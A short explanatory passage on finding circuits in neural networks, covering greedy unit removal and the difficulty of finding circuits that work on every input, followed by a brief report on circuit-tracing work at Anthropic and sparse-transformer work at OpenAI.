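But researchers may not need the smallest circuit. For one input, a program can try removing units one at a time, put back any unit whose removal changes the output, and stop when no more can be removed. This takes at most about a million runs for 1,000 units. On the map, the program might remove border 1–2 first and then be unable to get below nine units, but a nine-unit circuit can still be informative. A circuit that must work on every input is harder to find, because even checking a candidate can require an infeasible search.

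In March 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model whose size is not public. They used a substitute model whose 30 million components are easier to interpret, and reported that the method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. In November 2025 Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers in which almost every weight was zero. The circuits for simple tasks were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with similar loss, but the researchers had difficulty keeping the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.
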